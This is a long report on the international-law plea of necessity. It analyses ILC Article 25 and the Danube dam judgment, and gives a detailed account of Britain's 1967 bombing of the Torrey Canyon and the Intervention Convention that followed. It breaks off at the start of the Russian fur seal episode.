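# Necessity precedents for destroying or seizing foreign property: the Torrey Canyon, the Russian fur seals, the Estai and the Caroline

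## What the plea of necessity is and how a past act becomes a precedent

A state may not normally destroy or seize foreign property in places where it has no authority. A state that makes a plea of necessity accepts that its act would ordinarily breach an international obligation, but asks to be excused on the ground that the act was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The standard formulation is Article 25 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission (ILC) is a UN body of jurists that drafts statements of international law for states to consider, and its Articles are not a treaty.

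One of the Commission's own examples is the Torrey Canyon, a Liberian oil tanker that ran onto submerged rocks off Cornwall in March 1967. The wreck lay outside British territorial waters, but its oil threatened the English coast. Britain had aircraft that could bomb the ship but no legal authority over it, because it was foreign property under a foreign flag.

Bombing such a ship injures its owner, who loses property, and its flag state (the state where it is registered), whose authority over the ship is infringed. On the high seas, a ship normally answers to its flag state alone. The high seas are the waters beyond any state's territorial sea and, in modern law, beyond its exclusive economic zone, where the coastal state controls fishing and other resources. Other states may board the ship with the flag state's permission or in a few other cases, the oldest of which is piracy. A foreign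 navy that boards a merchant ship without such grounds exercises a power that belongs to the flag state, even if it damages nothing. If the dangerous object is in a harbour or a building, the territorial state can also complain, because foreign agents have exercised power on its territory.

The owner's financial loss is separate from the state's legal injury. The flag state may have a grievance even when insurance covers the owner's whole loss, and it may be indifferent to a loss that ruins the owner. The owner usually has no direct claim against the acting state under international law and depends on its home state to take up the case, which that state then pursues as a wrong to itself. The International Law Commission kept the two separate. Its rules on reparation cover what one state owes another and leave open anything a state may owe directly to a person or company.

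The distinction also affects the plea itself, since the interests weighed under Article 25 are those of states. Two tribunals hearing investors' claims after Argentina's financial collapse of 2001–02 also weighed the companies' interests. In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *Necessity in International Law*, Manton (2016) argues that this was a mistake, because the weighing exists out of respect for the equality of states and a company is not a state's equal. If that is right, the owner of a bombed ship cannot defeat the plea by proving ruin, but may still have a good case for compensation.

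### Why the other defences do not fit

The ILC recognises six circumstances that excuse a breach, and five of them fit a leaking foreign wreck badly. Consent requires the flag state's actual agreement before or during the act, so assuming it would have agreed is not enough. Self-defence requires an armed attack, and a leaking wreck is not one. Countermeasures are non-forcible breaches that a state commits to make another state stop its own wrongdoing, but the flag state of a stranded tanker may have done nothing wrong. Force majeure applies when an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes it materially impossible for a state to comply, as when a storm drives a military aircraft into foreign airspace. It does not cover a government that chooses to bomb a wreck. Distress covers an official who breaks a rule to save his or her own life or the lives of people in his or her care, so it does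 not extend to protecting coastlines or fisheries.

Necessity is the most awkward of the six defences because the acting state breaks its obligation deliberately, and the state that suffers may be entirely innocent. States may also abuse the plea. The International Law Commission's classic example of abuse is from August 1914, when the German Chancellor defended the occupation of Luxembourg and Belgium by telling the Reichstag that necessity knows no law. Partly because of this risk, the Commission attached strict conditions to the plea. The complaining state ordinarily bears the burden of proving responsibility, but a state that relies on any of the six defences must justify its own conduct, and often it alone knows the relevant facts.

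### The conditions in Article 25

The Commission wrote the article in the negative. A state may not invoke necessity unless its act meets every condition in the first paragraph, and even then it may not do so in either of the two situations described in the second paragraph.

The act must protect an essential interest. No fixed list of such interests exists, and the survival of the state need not be at stake. Under the 2001 text, the interest may belong to the international community as a whole. James Crawford, who steered the Articles to completion, later described this extension as a progressive development of the law, meaning a step beyond existing practice. Manton cites *Von Pezold v Zimbabwe* (2015) as a case that did not meet the requirement. The tribunal found that invasions of farms had threatened the political survival of the government and its president, but no essential interest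 of the country at large.

A grave and imminent peril must threaten that interest. In the *Russian Indemnity* arbitration of 1912, the Ottoman Empire blamed its finances for its late payment of a debt to Russia, but the tribunal thought it an exaggeration to say that paying about six million francs could endanger the empire's existence. Fear of a peril is not enough, but experts often disagree about hazards that have not yet struck, and the International Law Commission accepts some uncertainty about the future if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril.

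The act must also be the only way to protect the interest. A lawful alternative defeats the plea even if it is more expensive or less convenient, and alternatives include working with other states or through an international organisation. The plea does not excuse anything the state does beyond what the danger strictly requires. In the *M/V Saiga* case (1999), Guinea had applied its customs laws in parts of its exclusive economic zone. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea rejected its plea partly because Guinea had not shown that this was the only way to maximise its tax revenue from oil sold to fishing vessels.

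Tribunals have applied the "only way" requirement very unevenly. In the Argentine cases, the *CMS* tribunal noted that economists disagreed about what Argentina could have done, listed some other policies, such as adopting the dollar, and rejected the plea. The *LG&E* tribunal accepted that an economic recovery package was the only way to respond, without asking whether Argentina needed the particular measures it took. Manton thinks both tribunals went wrong and proposes that an alternative should count only if the state could have carried it out and it would have worked.

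A tribunal must also decide how effective a lawful alternative has to be to defeat the plea. A committee that reviewed the award in *Enron*, another of these cases, imagined an unlawful measure with a 90 per cent chance of being 90 per cent effective and a lawful one with a 50 per cent chance of being 60 per cent effective. Manton argues that a tribunal of lawyers cannot compare such percentages. In his view, if the lawful measure meets a minimum threshold of protecting the interest, the plea fails, however much better the unlawful measure would have been. That rule is hard on a government watching oil drift towards its coast, and its effect depends heavily on where the threshold lies.

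Next, the act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the affected state or of the international community as a whole. Roberto Ago, the Italian jurist who proposed the original version of the article, gave the Torrey Canyon as an example, saying that Britain's interest in avoiding serious pollution plainly outweighed the flag state's interest in preserving a wreck. Read literally, the condition limits the harm the act may do, but the International Law Commission explains it as a comparison. The interest saved must outweigh the interests sacrificed on a reasonable assessment, not just in the acting state's view.

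Two exclusions also apply. A state cannot plead necessity if the obligation it broke expressly or implicitly rules out the plea. The clearest example is the law of armed conflict, which, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains, is meant for emergencies and allows the plea only where one of its rules explicitly provides for it. Nor can a state plead necessity if it contributed substantially to the situation, as a coastal state might have done if its own pilot had put the tanker on the rocks. Manton would limit this second exclusion to states that deliberately brought about the danger. He bases this partly on a 1905 case in which Venezuela kept what was in substance a necessity defence against a French company's claim, although its own "grave error" in granting a concession on disputed land had caused the trouble.

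Separately, Article 26 prevents any of the six defences from excusing the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may depart. The prohibition of aggression is such a norm, and this limit matters in the Caroline case.

The obligation stays in force even when the plea succeeds, and the state must comply again as soon as the danger passes. Article 27 also leaves open whether the acting state should pay for material loss. The International Law Commission declined to say when payment is due and expects the states concerned to agree on it. But it regards the possibility of payment as a proper condition of the plea in certain cases, because otherwise a state could protect itself at the expense of an innocent one.

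### The Danube dam case

The fullest judicial treatment of these conditions is *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), a judgment of the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, which decides disputes between states. Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in a 1977 treaty to build a system of dams on the Danube for electricity, flood control and navigation. In 1989 Hungary suspended and then abandoned much of its share of the work. It pleaded a "state of ecological necessity", arguing that the project would ruin wetlands and damage the riverside wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water.

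Both governments accepted the ILC's 1980 draft of Article 25, then numbered 33, as the test. The International Court of Justice went further and declared that customary international law recognises necessity as an excuse, though only exceptionally, and that the conditions relevant to the case reflect custom. Writers still dispute how far Article 25 reflects custom. The Court added that a state must meet all the conditions and is "not the sole judge" of whether it has. In practice a government facing an emergency will decide for itself, since no court can rule in time, but its own conviction does not settle the legal question afterwards.

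Hungary met the first condition, because the Court readily accepted that the region's natural environment was an essential interest, but it failed nearly all the others. The Court found the dangers long-term and uncertain, a view supported by Hungary's repeated requests for more studies. Hungary also had other means of protecting the environment and its water supply. It could have discharged gravel into the river below the dam to protect the bed, or treated river water for drinking, and it did not matter that treatment would have cost more. Hungary had also helped cause the situation, since early in 1989 it asked for the works to go faster and three months later it suspended them. Given these findings, the Court did not need to weigh Hungary's interests against Czechoslovakia's.

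In the most contested passage of its judgment, the International Court of Justice equated imminence with immediacy or proximity, but allowed that a distant peril may count as imminent once it is established that its realisation is "certain and inevitable". Manton objects that this replaces nearness with likelihood and sets the required likelihood impossibly high, since nobody can prove that a harm which has not happened was bound to happen. The criticism is persuasive, and the ILC's later wording about evidence available at the time is easier to apply. Manton still agrees that Hungary deserved to lose, because much of its case relied on gaps in knowledge rather than positive evidence of danger.

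Hungary had conceded that even a valid plea would not release it from compensating its partner. The Court found Czechoslovakia at fault as well, for putting a substitute scheme into operation on its own, and held that each side must compensate the other.

The judgment is strong authority on the conditions for necessity, but a poor guide to applying them to a bombed or captured ship, because Hungary had stopped construction on its own territory and had not touched anyone's property abroad. Lawyers have to look instead at how states have acted in the past.

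### How a single act becomes evidence of law

Customary international law consists of rules that bind states because states both follow them in practice and accept them as law. States regularly roll out red carpets for visiting presidents, but this practice is not customary law because no government thinks the law requires it. Lawyers call acceptance as law *opinio juris*, meaning the belief that the law requires or permits the conduct, as distinct from finding it convenient or putting up with it.

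One incident cannot create a general custom, but it can serve alongside others as evidence of one. Its weight as evidence depends on what the governments involved did and said. Necessity is an excuse for a breach, so if the acting state had a legal right to do what it did, there was nothing to excuse, and we can learn little about the plea from the episode.

Lawyers therefore ask four questions about any such episode: what the state did, which obligation that broke, what reason the state gave at the time, and who objected. A state that invokes necessity makes a legal claim to which others can respond. If it acts without offering a legal reason, later writers have to supply one. A protest, usually a diplomatic note, shows that the affected state rejected either the excuse in general or its use on those facts, and the difference is important. Silence may signal acceptance, but it may also come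 from indifference or a wish to avoid a dispute over a wreck.

The fourth question is how the matter ended, and the evidence here is often ambiguous. Governments sometimes pay compensation while denying that they owe it. A later treaty may mean that states thought the power to act already existed and wanted to regulate it, or that they wanted to create a power they doubted existed.

In its commentary on Article 25, the International Law Commission cites four episodes in which a state destroyed, seized or restricted foreign ships to avert what it called an urgent danger. This report applies the four questions to each episode, in order of how far the act intruded on another state's authority: the wreck of the Torrey Canyon off Cornwall, British sealing ships in the North Pacific, the Spanish trawler Estai off Newfoundland, and the American steamer Caroline, moored on the United States side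 of the Niagara River.

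## Britain's bombing of the Torrey Canyon in 1967

Britain's bombing of the Torrey Canyon intruded least on another state's authority of the four episodes. By the time the aircraft attacked, the tanker was a wreck in three pieces on a reef in the open sea, with some of its oil still in the tanks. The International Law Commission's brief summary says that Britain successfully bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil after other remedies had failed. It adds that Britain gave no legal justification but stressed the extreme danger, and that no international protest followed. The summary is broadly right, but it overstates the bombing's success and omits the few things ministers said about the law. The absence of protest also has explanations that have little to do with necessity.

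### From the grounding to the bombing

The ship had ties to several countries. According to *Ships that Changed the Law* (2017), by the Australian judge Rares, it belonged to the Barracuda Tanker Corporation, a Bermudian company in which the American firm Union Oil had a stake. It flew the Liberian flag, had an Italian captain and crew, and was on charter to British Petroleum (BP), in which the British government held shares. It was carrying crude oil from Kuwait to Milford Haven in Wales, 119,328 tons of it according to *International Maritime Conventions Volume III*.

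On Saturday 18 March 1967 the captain of the Torrey Canyon, Pastrengo Rugiati, needed to reach Milford Haven for that night's high tide, or his heavily laden ship would have to wait about a week to enter. Overnight currents had pushed the ship off course, and the correction he ordered took it towards the Seven Stones, a reef between Land's End and the Isles of Scilly. When he tried to turn away, the ship was still on autopilot and did not respond. It struck the reef at about 8.50 in the morning, in good visibility, at about 17 knots. About 30,000 tons of oil escaped almost at once. A Liberian board of investigation later blamed the accident solely on the captain's negligence.

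Two days later, the defence secretary, Denis Healey, told the House of Commons that the wreck lay 15 miles west of Land's End and 7 miles from St Martin's, one of the Scilly islands, according to Hansard (1967), the official parliamentary record. Britain then claimed only three miles of territorial sea. It now claims twelve, which puts the reef within its territorial waters.

The Navy began spraying the slick with detergent that day. On Sunday the owners hired a Dutch salvage firm, which thought it could float the ship off. On Monday the Navy's chief salvage officer went aboard and judged the attempt worthwhile. On Tuesday an explosion killed the captain of the salvage team. The weather then worsened, and by Saturday 25 March oil was coming ashore in Cornwall.

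Ministers met in Cornwall on Easter Sunday, 26 March. They decided they would need more drastic action if the salvors could not free the ship by Tuesday, the last day of the spring tides (the highest tides of the lunar cycle). That evening, as they flew home, gales broke the ship in two. Roy Jenkins, the Home Secretary, later explained that this seemed at first to improve the odds, because the stern was stuck fast but the bow might float free. By late Monday there was no longer any hope of that.

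Almost 44 hours passed between the break-up and the first attack on the wreck. Jenkins defended the delay in the Commons on 10 April. The scientists had wanted more time to prepare, and ministers told them to cut corners. The Navy also had to tow away the Seven Stones lightship and warn shipping, and the crews of many small boats listened for warnings only at nine in the morning. At about four on Tuesday afternoon, at low water, naval aircraft began bombing, and the Royal Air Force dropped aviation fuel to feed the flames. The forces used 62,000 pounds of bombs, about a quarter of which missed, as well as rockets and napalm. The fire died down, and the forces needed two more days of attacks to finish the remaining tanks.

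### What Britain tried or ruled out first

The government considered four alternatives to bombing: pumping the oil off, refloating the ship, burning it early and blowing it open with demolition charges. Only pumping and refloating bear directly on the "only way" condition in Article 25, because the owners wanted their ship saved and Britain could have helped them without breaking any obligation. Burning or blowing up the tanker without their agreement would have infringed the same rights as bombing it, so those options are mainly relevant to whether Britain chose a sensible method and time.

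Pumping the oil into other tankers would have been best for everyone, but the government considered it impractical. According to Hansard, Prime Minister Harold Wilson told the Commons on 4 April that the ship's own pumps were out of action and that a naval survey had found no way for a large enough tanker to get close in reasonable safety. Jenkins added that moving the 90,000 tons still on board would have taken many weeks, perhaps months, of calm weather, which nobody could count on. A spark from the equipment could also have ignited the gas. Some MPs were unconvinced. Peter Bessell, who sat for a Cornish seat, asked why salvors who could put air compressors on the ship could not put pumps there. Lieutenant-Commander Maydon, another MP, described a method that he said had worked before, in which a small tanker held itself downwind on a long cable while floating hoses carried the oil across.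 But Sir John Hobson, a former Attorney General who closed the debate for the opposition, accepted that pumping was impossible.

The government backed the plan to refloat the ship. The spring tides would raise the water over the reef until 27 and 28 March, and the Dutch firm believed this would be enough. Salvors usually earn nothing if they fail, so the firm had a strong incentive to keep trying. Jenkins said ministers had relied more on the Navy's salvage officer, who boarded the ship four times, than on the firm. In its White Paper on the disaster (Cmnd. 3246), the government admitted that the chances of success were lower than the salvors believed. It never told Parliament how much lower, and Hobson complained that nobody could say whether the experts had put the chances at 10, 20 or 50 per cent. John Nott, the local MP, said he thought no ship had come off the Seven Stones in 60 years.

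Britain refused to let the tanker into British waters even if it was refloated. According to the White Paper, the preferred outcome was to tow it into the mid-Atlantic and sink it, and the government was arranging to buy out the salvors for this purpose. So even after a successful salvage, Britain might have wanted to destroy a foreign ship, though it would have had time to negotiate a price.

On Sunday 19 March, BP advised the government to set fire to the ship if it could not be refloated and the law allowed. The next day, Nott urged the prime minister to look into burning the tanker while most of its oil was still on board. Ministers were wary because another tanker, the British Crown, had caught fire in the Persian Gulf in August 1966 and burned for about two months, yet roughly half its cargo survived. A fire on the Torrey Canyon might also have burst its sides and released the oil unburnt.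 Scientists were still working out how to ignite oil on the sea, and their practical experiments were not ready until the Easter weekend.

The government is most open to criticism for not laying demolition charges earlier. Jenkins said that its advisers had always thought charges on the deck would open the tanks more precisely than bombs, but that storms in the second half of the week made it impossible to lay them. Sir Keith Joseph, who led for the opposition, asked why nobody had laid them in the calm first days, while the salvage went on. Wilson answered that the ship was a floating bomb on which even hammering a nail might cause an explosion. Joseph pointed out that the crew and the salvors had been on board at the time, facing the same risk. Rear-Admiral Morgan Giles, another MP, called the task simple and said he had done it himself in 1940, when the Admiralty was fitting out old tankers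 to burn a German invasion fleet.

Britain had a fairly strong legal case under the "only way" condition. By the afternoon of 28 March nobody could pump the oil off or save the ship, and no lawful alternative remained. But this was partly because Britain had waited, and the second of the two big spills came when the ship broke up on the Sunday. The condition gives a government a stronger case if it tries everything else first, and doing so here probably made the pollution worse.

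### A gamble that burned about a third of the cargo

Wilson called the decision to bomb the wreck "a great gamble". The oil lay in 16 separate tanks under a steel deck nearly an inch and a half thick, and bombs might open the tanks without igniting the oil. Scientists had burned 1,000 gallons of Kuwaiti crude on an inland lake and left no noxious residue. But on Tuesday morning, hours before the attack, the forces tried the same fire-raising methods on a slick of about eight square miles near Wolf Rock and failed to ignite it. This seemed to rule out burning any oil that poured from the broken tanks into the sea, but the government went ahead with the bombing.

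Bombing the ship was a risk, but a more reasonable one than the failed test suggests. On the first Monday, bombing could have released 90,000 tons of oil that might otherwise have stayed in the ship. Eight days later the sea was already breaking up the hull, so the oil still on board would probably have escaped anyway, and bombing gave it some chance of burning.

Anthony Greenwood, the housing minister, who ran the clean-up on the coast, told the Commons on 10 April that an estimated 40,000 tons of oil had burned in the ship. That would mean about a third of the cargo burned and nearly 80,000 tons escaped. The estimate was uncertain because divers had not yet been able to inspect the wreck. The navy minister, Maurice Foley, reported in a written answer in Hansard that aerial reconnaissance had shown all the tanks were open and empty, but this did not show whether the oil had burned or leaked.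 Rares writes that almost the whole cargo had leaked by Easter Monday, which does not fit with 40,000 tons burning over the next three days. Greenwood's figure seems more reliable because he had reports from people at the scene, though he also had an obvious interest in a high number.

The bombing destroyed most of the remaining oil but did not save the coast. Oil fouled about 120 miles of Cornish shore and 50 miles of Normandy, and several MPs thought unusually persistent northerly winds had done more than the government to protect English beaches. The maritime lawyer Griggs writes in *Extending the Frontiers of Liability* that the government bombed the wreck in a "mistaken belief" about what it would achieve. The International Law Commission's word "successfully" describes the fire in the tanks much better than it describes the protection of Cornwall, the interest Britain was acting for.

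This does not defeat the plea of necessity, because the test under Article 25 is what a government could reasonably have thought at the time. But the episode is a weaker model than it first appears, because Britain bombed the ship after most of the damage was done and with a doubtful chance of success.

### What ministers said about the law

Before the bombing, ministers spoke as though they needed the owners' permission. Healey told the Commons on 20 March that the ship was on the high seas and that Britain could not set fire to it until the company's representatives agreed. Foley said much the same that morning. According to Hobson, Foley was still telling reporters on 24 March that the experts would settle how to destroy the tanker once the owners had decided whether to declare it a total wreck.

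Afterwards, the government wrote in the White Paper that neither financial nor legal considerations had inhibited it at any stage. Wilson repeated this on 4 April and added that nothing would have held the government back if it had decided that it needed to act contrary to normal international law and practice. He also said that the reef's position outside British waters had not deterred ministers from doing anything they thought right. Joseph found this "almost boastful indifference to the law" odd, and suspected that it was meant to hide how much the law had worried ministers in the first week. David Owen, a Labour MP and later foreign secretary, hoped the passage meant only that no legal obstacle had arisen, and rejected the idea that a country could flout international law because its own shores were in danger.

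Greenwood tried to undo the damage done by the phrase when he closed the debate on 10 April. He said it did not mean that the government had contemplated a breach, and that earlier action against the ship "would have been justifiable under international law", according to Hansard. He did not explain why, and a few minutes later he admitted that "we are not absolutely clear" about the legal position.

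The closest thing to an explanation came from the opposition. Hobson argued that the existing convention on oil pollution obliged shipowners to take reasonable precautions after an accident to limit the escape of oil. He said that the Torrey Canyon's owners had failed to do so, and that Britain could therefore have done it for them. The Attorney General, Sir Elwyn Jones, indicated his assent from the government bench. The theory is weak, because the clause Hobson cited excuses a shipowner from the ban on discharging oil if the owner takes such precautions, and gives a coastal state no power over a foreign ship on the high seas. Hobson himself said later in the same speech that the convention did not cover accidental discharges or wrecks.

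The Commission's statement that Britain advanced no legal justification needs a small correction. One minister asserted that destroying the ship was lawful, and the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, hinted at an argument for why. Wilson said that the Attorney General had been working on the legal aspects almost from the day of the wreck, but of that work Wilson told the House only about the plan to sue the owners.

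British ministers stressed the danger to the coast and the failure of all other measures, which are the facts a plea of necessity relies on. But they did not plead necessity, because they never admitted a breach. They variously said that they needed consent, that the law would not have stopped them, and that the law was on their side. The International Law Commission applied the label of necessity years later.

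### The owners, the flag state and the neighbours

Britain would hardly have needed an excuse for the bombing if the owners had agreed to it. Foley met representatives of the owners of the ship and the cargo in the first week, and neither objected to the plan to refloat the ship, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard. In the week of the bombing, a government lawyer discussed Britain's possible liability for firing the ship with solicitors for the owners and their insurers. An MP recalled in the debate that Wilson had said the government did not seek the owners' permission to bomb. A Colonel Wooton, who leased an island fouled by the oil, claimed damages from Barracuda. Its lawyers replied that the bombing had released most of the oil, and that Britain had carried it out without the owners' "consent or connivance".

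It is less clear whether the owners had abandoned the ship. The International Law Commission wrote in its 1980 commentary that they seemed to have done so, and that the bombing would have been lawful even if they had opposed it. The ministers who defended the operation in April 1967 did not claim that the owners had given the ship up. The salvage had plainly failed and nobody was trying to save the wreck, but that did not amount to a formal surrender of rights, and the letter to Colonel Wooton suggests that the owners were careful not to concede anything.

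The owners had little reason to complain, though. Their ship had broken up, they had insurance, and governments were about to sue them for millions. The bombing was more useful to them as a defence in those lawsuits than as grounds for a claim. It was also unclear whether they could have sued. In *Canyon law*, published in the *Spectator* in the week of the attack, Cline (1967) wrote that an Englishman whose property the government destroyed would normally have a good claim to compensation, but that against a foreigner the government might be able to plead "act of state", a defence that keeps some official acts abroad out of the English courts.

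The ship's owners had no obvious government to take up their case. Barracuda was based in Bermuda, a British colony, so the state responsible for protecting the company was the one that had bombed its ship. The United States could have taken an interest on behalf of Union Oil, but it does not seem to have played much part. According to Hansard, the British government told Parliament that it had never asked the American embassy to press the owners to abandon the ship.

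Liberia, whose authority over the ship Britain had infringed, investigated the grounding but did not protest against the bombing. It ran one of the world's largest shipping registers. British politicians were already attacking such "flags of convenience", and John Dunwoody, a Cornish MP, read out a reference book's description of Liberia's low fees and lack of control over the ships that flew its flag. A protest would have helped these critics, because Liberia would have been defending the wreck against the victims of the captain's negligence.

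France had the strongest practical complaint, because oil from the wreck was reaching its beaches. Hobson mentioned French press reports that France would claim against Britain for its handling of the fire, and asked whether any claim had arrived. Greenwood did not answer directly, but said that a French minister had written to thank Britain for its help. France later sued the shipowner.

Silence is good evidence of acceptance only when a state had a reason to object, and here the reasons were weak. The ship was worthless, the home state was Britain, and the flag state had reputational reasons to keep quiet. Still, the silence has some value as evidence. A flag state's authority on the high seas does not depend on the value of the ship, and Liberia could easily have reserved its legal position in a short note. The Commission also observed in 1980 that there had been no strong reaction in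 principle when people first discussed destroying the tanker, when it might still have been worth saving. Governments evidently did not regard the bombing of a leaking wreck as an outrage. Their silence does not show whether they thought Britain had a right to do it, had a good excuse or had simply done them no harm.

### Claims and settlement

By 10 April the operation had cost Britain about £2 million. The day after the last attack, the government's lawyers notified the owners that Britain would claim damages.

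To win their claim, the governments had to prove fault, because English courts had held in *Esso v Southport* that a captain who dumped oil to save his ship and crew could plead necessity against the owners of a fouled shore, at least if he had not been negligent. Proving fault looked easy enough given how the Torrey Canyon's captain had navigated. Finding something to seize was harder, since the ship was gone and its Bermudian owners were ordinarily outside the English courts' jurisdiction. Someone suggested that seizing a lifeboat from the wreck, which was lying in Penzance, might be enough to bring a case.

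Britain issued a writ in London on 4 May 1967 that named the Torrey Canyon's two sister ships, and waited for a chance to arrest one of them. In July one of the two, the Lake Palourde, needed two coils of wire rope, and its owners arranged a delivery outside Singapore's three-mile limit. The delivery boat did not appear, so the ship went into the harbour. Within minutes a lawyer for the British government and a court bailiff had boarded it, and the bailiff fixed an arrest warrant to the mast. An insurer's bond for $8.4 million freed the ship five days later. French lawyers chased the ship out of Singapore in a launch but gave up at the three-mile limit. They had it arrested in Rotterdam the following year.

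English law allowed the owners to limit their liability to about £1.75 million, roughly a quarter of what Britain and France wanted. In November 1969 the two governments settled for £3 million, which did not cover their losses. Because they settled, no court ruled on whether the bombing was lawful, or on the owners' argument that it had released most of the oil. Only the shipowner paid, so the episode offers no guidance on whether a state that acts out of necessity must pay for what it destroys.

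### The 1969 Intervention Convention

Before the claims were under way, Britain asked for an early meeting of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organisation (IMCO, now the International Maritime Organization), the UN agency for shipping. Reuters reported that Britain wanted the two-day session to consider whether the law of the sea should change in light of the wreck. IMCO's work led to a diplomatic conference in Brussels in November 1969, which adopted two treaties. One made tanker owners liable for oil pollution without proof of fault, up to a limit, and required them to carry insurance. It also let governments recover the cost of reasonable measures to prevent pollution. The other, known for short as the Intervention Convention, covered the kind of action Britain had taken against the ship. It came into force in 1975.

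The Intervention Convention allows a party to take the measures on the high seas that are necessary to prevent, reduce or eliminate a "grave and imminent danger" to its coastline or related interests from oil pollution. The danger must follow a maritime casualty, such as a collision or stranding, and must reasonably be expected to have major harmful consequences. Related interests include fishing, tourism, public health and wildlife. Warships and other government ships on non-commercial service are exempt. The Torrey Canyon would have qualified easily, since Wilson valued the tourist trade in the areas at risk at more than £100 million a year.

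Before it acts, the coastal state must consult the other states affected, particularly the flag state. It must also notify any people or companies that it knows have interests the measures are likely to affect, and consider their views. It may consult independent experts from a list that the shipping agency keeps. It does not need anyone's consent, which is the main difference from the position Healey described on 20 March 1967.

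In cases of extreme urgency, the state may act without consulting or notifying anyone, or break off consultations already under way. Britain could reasonably have relied on this exception for the 44 hours after the ship broke up. It would have had a weaker case for saying that it had no time to contact Liberia in the previous eight days, when it was already discussing whether to burn the ship. Whatever the urgency, the state must do its best to avoid risk to human life, and it must report what it has done without delay to the states and owners concerned and to the head of the agency.

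Under the Convention, the measures must be proportionate to the actual or threatened damage, must not go beyond what is reasonably necessary and must stop once they have achieved their purpose. The state must weigh how extensive and probable the damage would be if it did nothing, how likely the measures are to work, and how much damage they might cause. This is close to the comparison of percentages that Manton thinks a tribunal of lawyers cannot carry out. Bombing the intact ship on 20 March would have been hard to defend on these factors, because the salvors were still hopeful and there was no tested way of lighting the oil. By 28 March further pollution was almost certain and the ship could no longer be saved, so even a measure with a doubtful chance of success might be justified.

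Under the Convention, a state must pay compensation only for damage caused by exceeding the limits, so it owes the shipowner nothing if it stays within them. Hobson had suggested a more generous rule in 1967. He thought that if Britain had burned the tanker early, it could have paid the owners for their lost chance of saving it. For a £4 million ship with a 10 per cent chance of survival, that would have been £400,000. The drafters in Brussels left that loss with the owner. Disputes that the parties cannot settle go to conciliation and then to arbitration.

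In 1973 a protocol extended these powers to substances other than oil. It includes a list of substances, and a state that intervenes against an unlisted one has to show that the substance could reasonably have posed a danger comparable to that of the listed ones. Article 221 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea preserves the right of states, under both customary law and treaties, to take proportionate measures beyond their territorial sea against pollution from a maritime casualty that may reasonably be expected to have major harmful consequences. It does not repeat the words "grave and imminent danger", so its threshold is arguably lower.

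States can use these powers for much milder measures than bombing. The Federal Court of Australia's *Salvage Learnings from the Thor Commander* describes how the Australian maritime authority used the law implementing the Convention when a ship was about 12 nautical miles from the nearest reef. It ordered the ship to accept a tow and a nearby vessel to provide one. Rares remarks that "happily, no one has used as a precedent" Britain's handling of the Torrey Canyon. The remark is fair about Britain's method of dealing with the oil spill, though lawyers constantly cite the legal side of the case.

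### Did the treaty confirm a right or create one?

On one reading, coastal states could already act against such dangers in 1967, and the Convention only regulated how. Emanuelli's *The Right of Intervention of Coastal States on the High Seas* opens with a quotation saying that a state need not wait for a danger to enter its territory and may use a "protective jurisdiction" beyond its borders to stop it. Greenwood's claim that earlier action would have been justifiable also supports this reading. The Convention's preamble records the parties' conviction that such exceptional measures do not affect the freedom of the high seas, which seems to describe the law as they understood it. The parties also preserved any rights that existed apart from the treaty, and Article 221 refers expressly to a customary right.

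On the other reading, there was a gap in the law and the Convention filled it. Britain's own note to IMCO, which Rares quotes, supports this. The British government wrote that the wreck of a tanker on the high seas had never before had such serious effects on a coast, and that international law therefore did not "take adequately into account" the interests of the countries affected. Hobson wanted a new convention to include a right for threatened states to remove the source of pollution, which suggests he did not think they clearly had it already. The Convention also confers its powers on "Parties", as one would expect if states were granting each other new powers.

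The second reading fits the evidence from 1967 better. Britain told an international organisation just after the bombing that the law was inadequate, and its ministers could not agree on what the law was. Article 221 is good evidence of a customary right, but it dates from 15 years later, and the right may well have developed in between, partly because of the Convention.

The bombing's value as a precedent for necessity also depends on whether coastal states already had a right to intervene. If they did, the case is little evidence for the plea. If they did not, the bombing was a breach, and other states' tolerance of it is at least some evidence that they would excuse a breach in similar circumstances. Those most inclined to defend the bombing as lawful are therefore, perhaps unintentionally, arguing that it should be removed from the Commission's list. The question has been less likely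 to arise in this form since 1975, because a party to the Convention that destroys another party's leaking tanker within the Convention's limits is exercising a right and does not need to plead necessity.

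## Russia's seizure of British sealing ships in 1892 and its ban of 1893

Russia's dispute with Britain over fur seals went further than the Torrey Canyon case, because the ships were sound, their crews were at work and their flag state objected. In the summer of 1892, Russian vessels seized British sealing schooners, mostly Canadian, around the Commander Islands in the North Pacific. In February 1893, Russia announced a ban on sealing within 10 miles of its coast and 30 miles of its islands. Later accounts often merge these separate acts. The seizures deprived foreigners of their property, but Russia argued necessity to justify the ban.

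### Why sealing at sea threatened the herds

According to Stanley-Brown's *Past and Future of the Fur Seal*, northern fur seals bred mainly on the Commander Islands (Bering Island and Copper Island, off Kamchatka) and the Pribilof Islands, which the United States had acquired with Alaska. The seals come ashore in summer and crowd into colonies called rookeries. Hunters on land could pick out young males, which a herd can spare because one bull mates with many females.

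Hunters at sea had no such choice. A treaty of 1911, reprinted in *Fur Seal Convention Text*, defines pelagic sealing as killing, capturing or pursuing fur seals at sea in any manner. Schooners put out small boats, and the hunters shot whatever seals they met. In a pleading printed by the U.S. Department of State, the American government acknowledged that most of the seals taken by the schooner James Hamilton Lewis in 1891 were female. An advocate before the Bering Sea tribunal of 1893 said that 85 per cent of the North Pacific catch was female, and that most of these females were pregnant. Nursing mothers also swam far out to feed, and their pups starved ashore if the mothers did not return. A three-mile limit, the usual width of territorial waters at the time, therefore gave the herd little protection.

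The fear of extinction was reasonable. Stanley-Brown wrote that the southern fur seal had once lived in at least thirty places and numbered millions, but that by his time only three places still supplied skins, usually fewer than 15,000 a year. In *The Russian Fur-Seal Islands*, the naturalist Stejneger wrote that his first visit to the Commander Islands, in 1882–83, fell in the industry's best days. He returned in 1895 to study its decline. We cannot infer from the decline how much hunters at sea were to blame, since Russia was also killing tens of thousands of seals on land each year.

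British policy had made Russia's problem worse. To calm a similar quarrel with the United States, Britain had barred its ships from sealing in the eastern Bering Sea in 1891 and again in 1892. Sealers who obeyed could still hunt on the Russian side.

### Six schooners, all taken outside territorial waters

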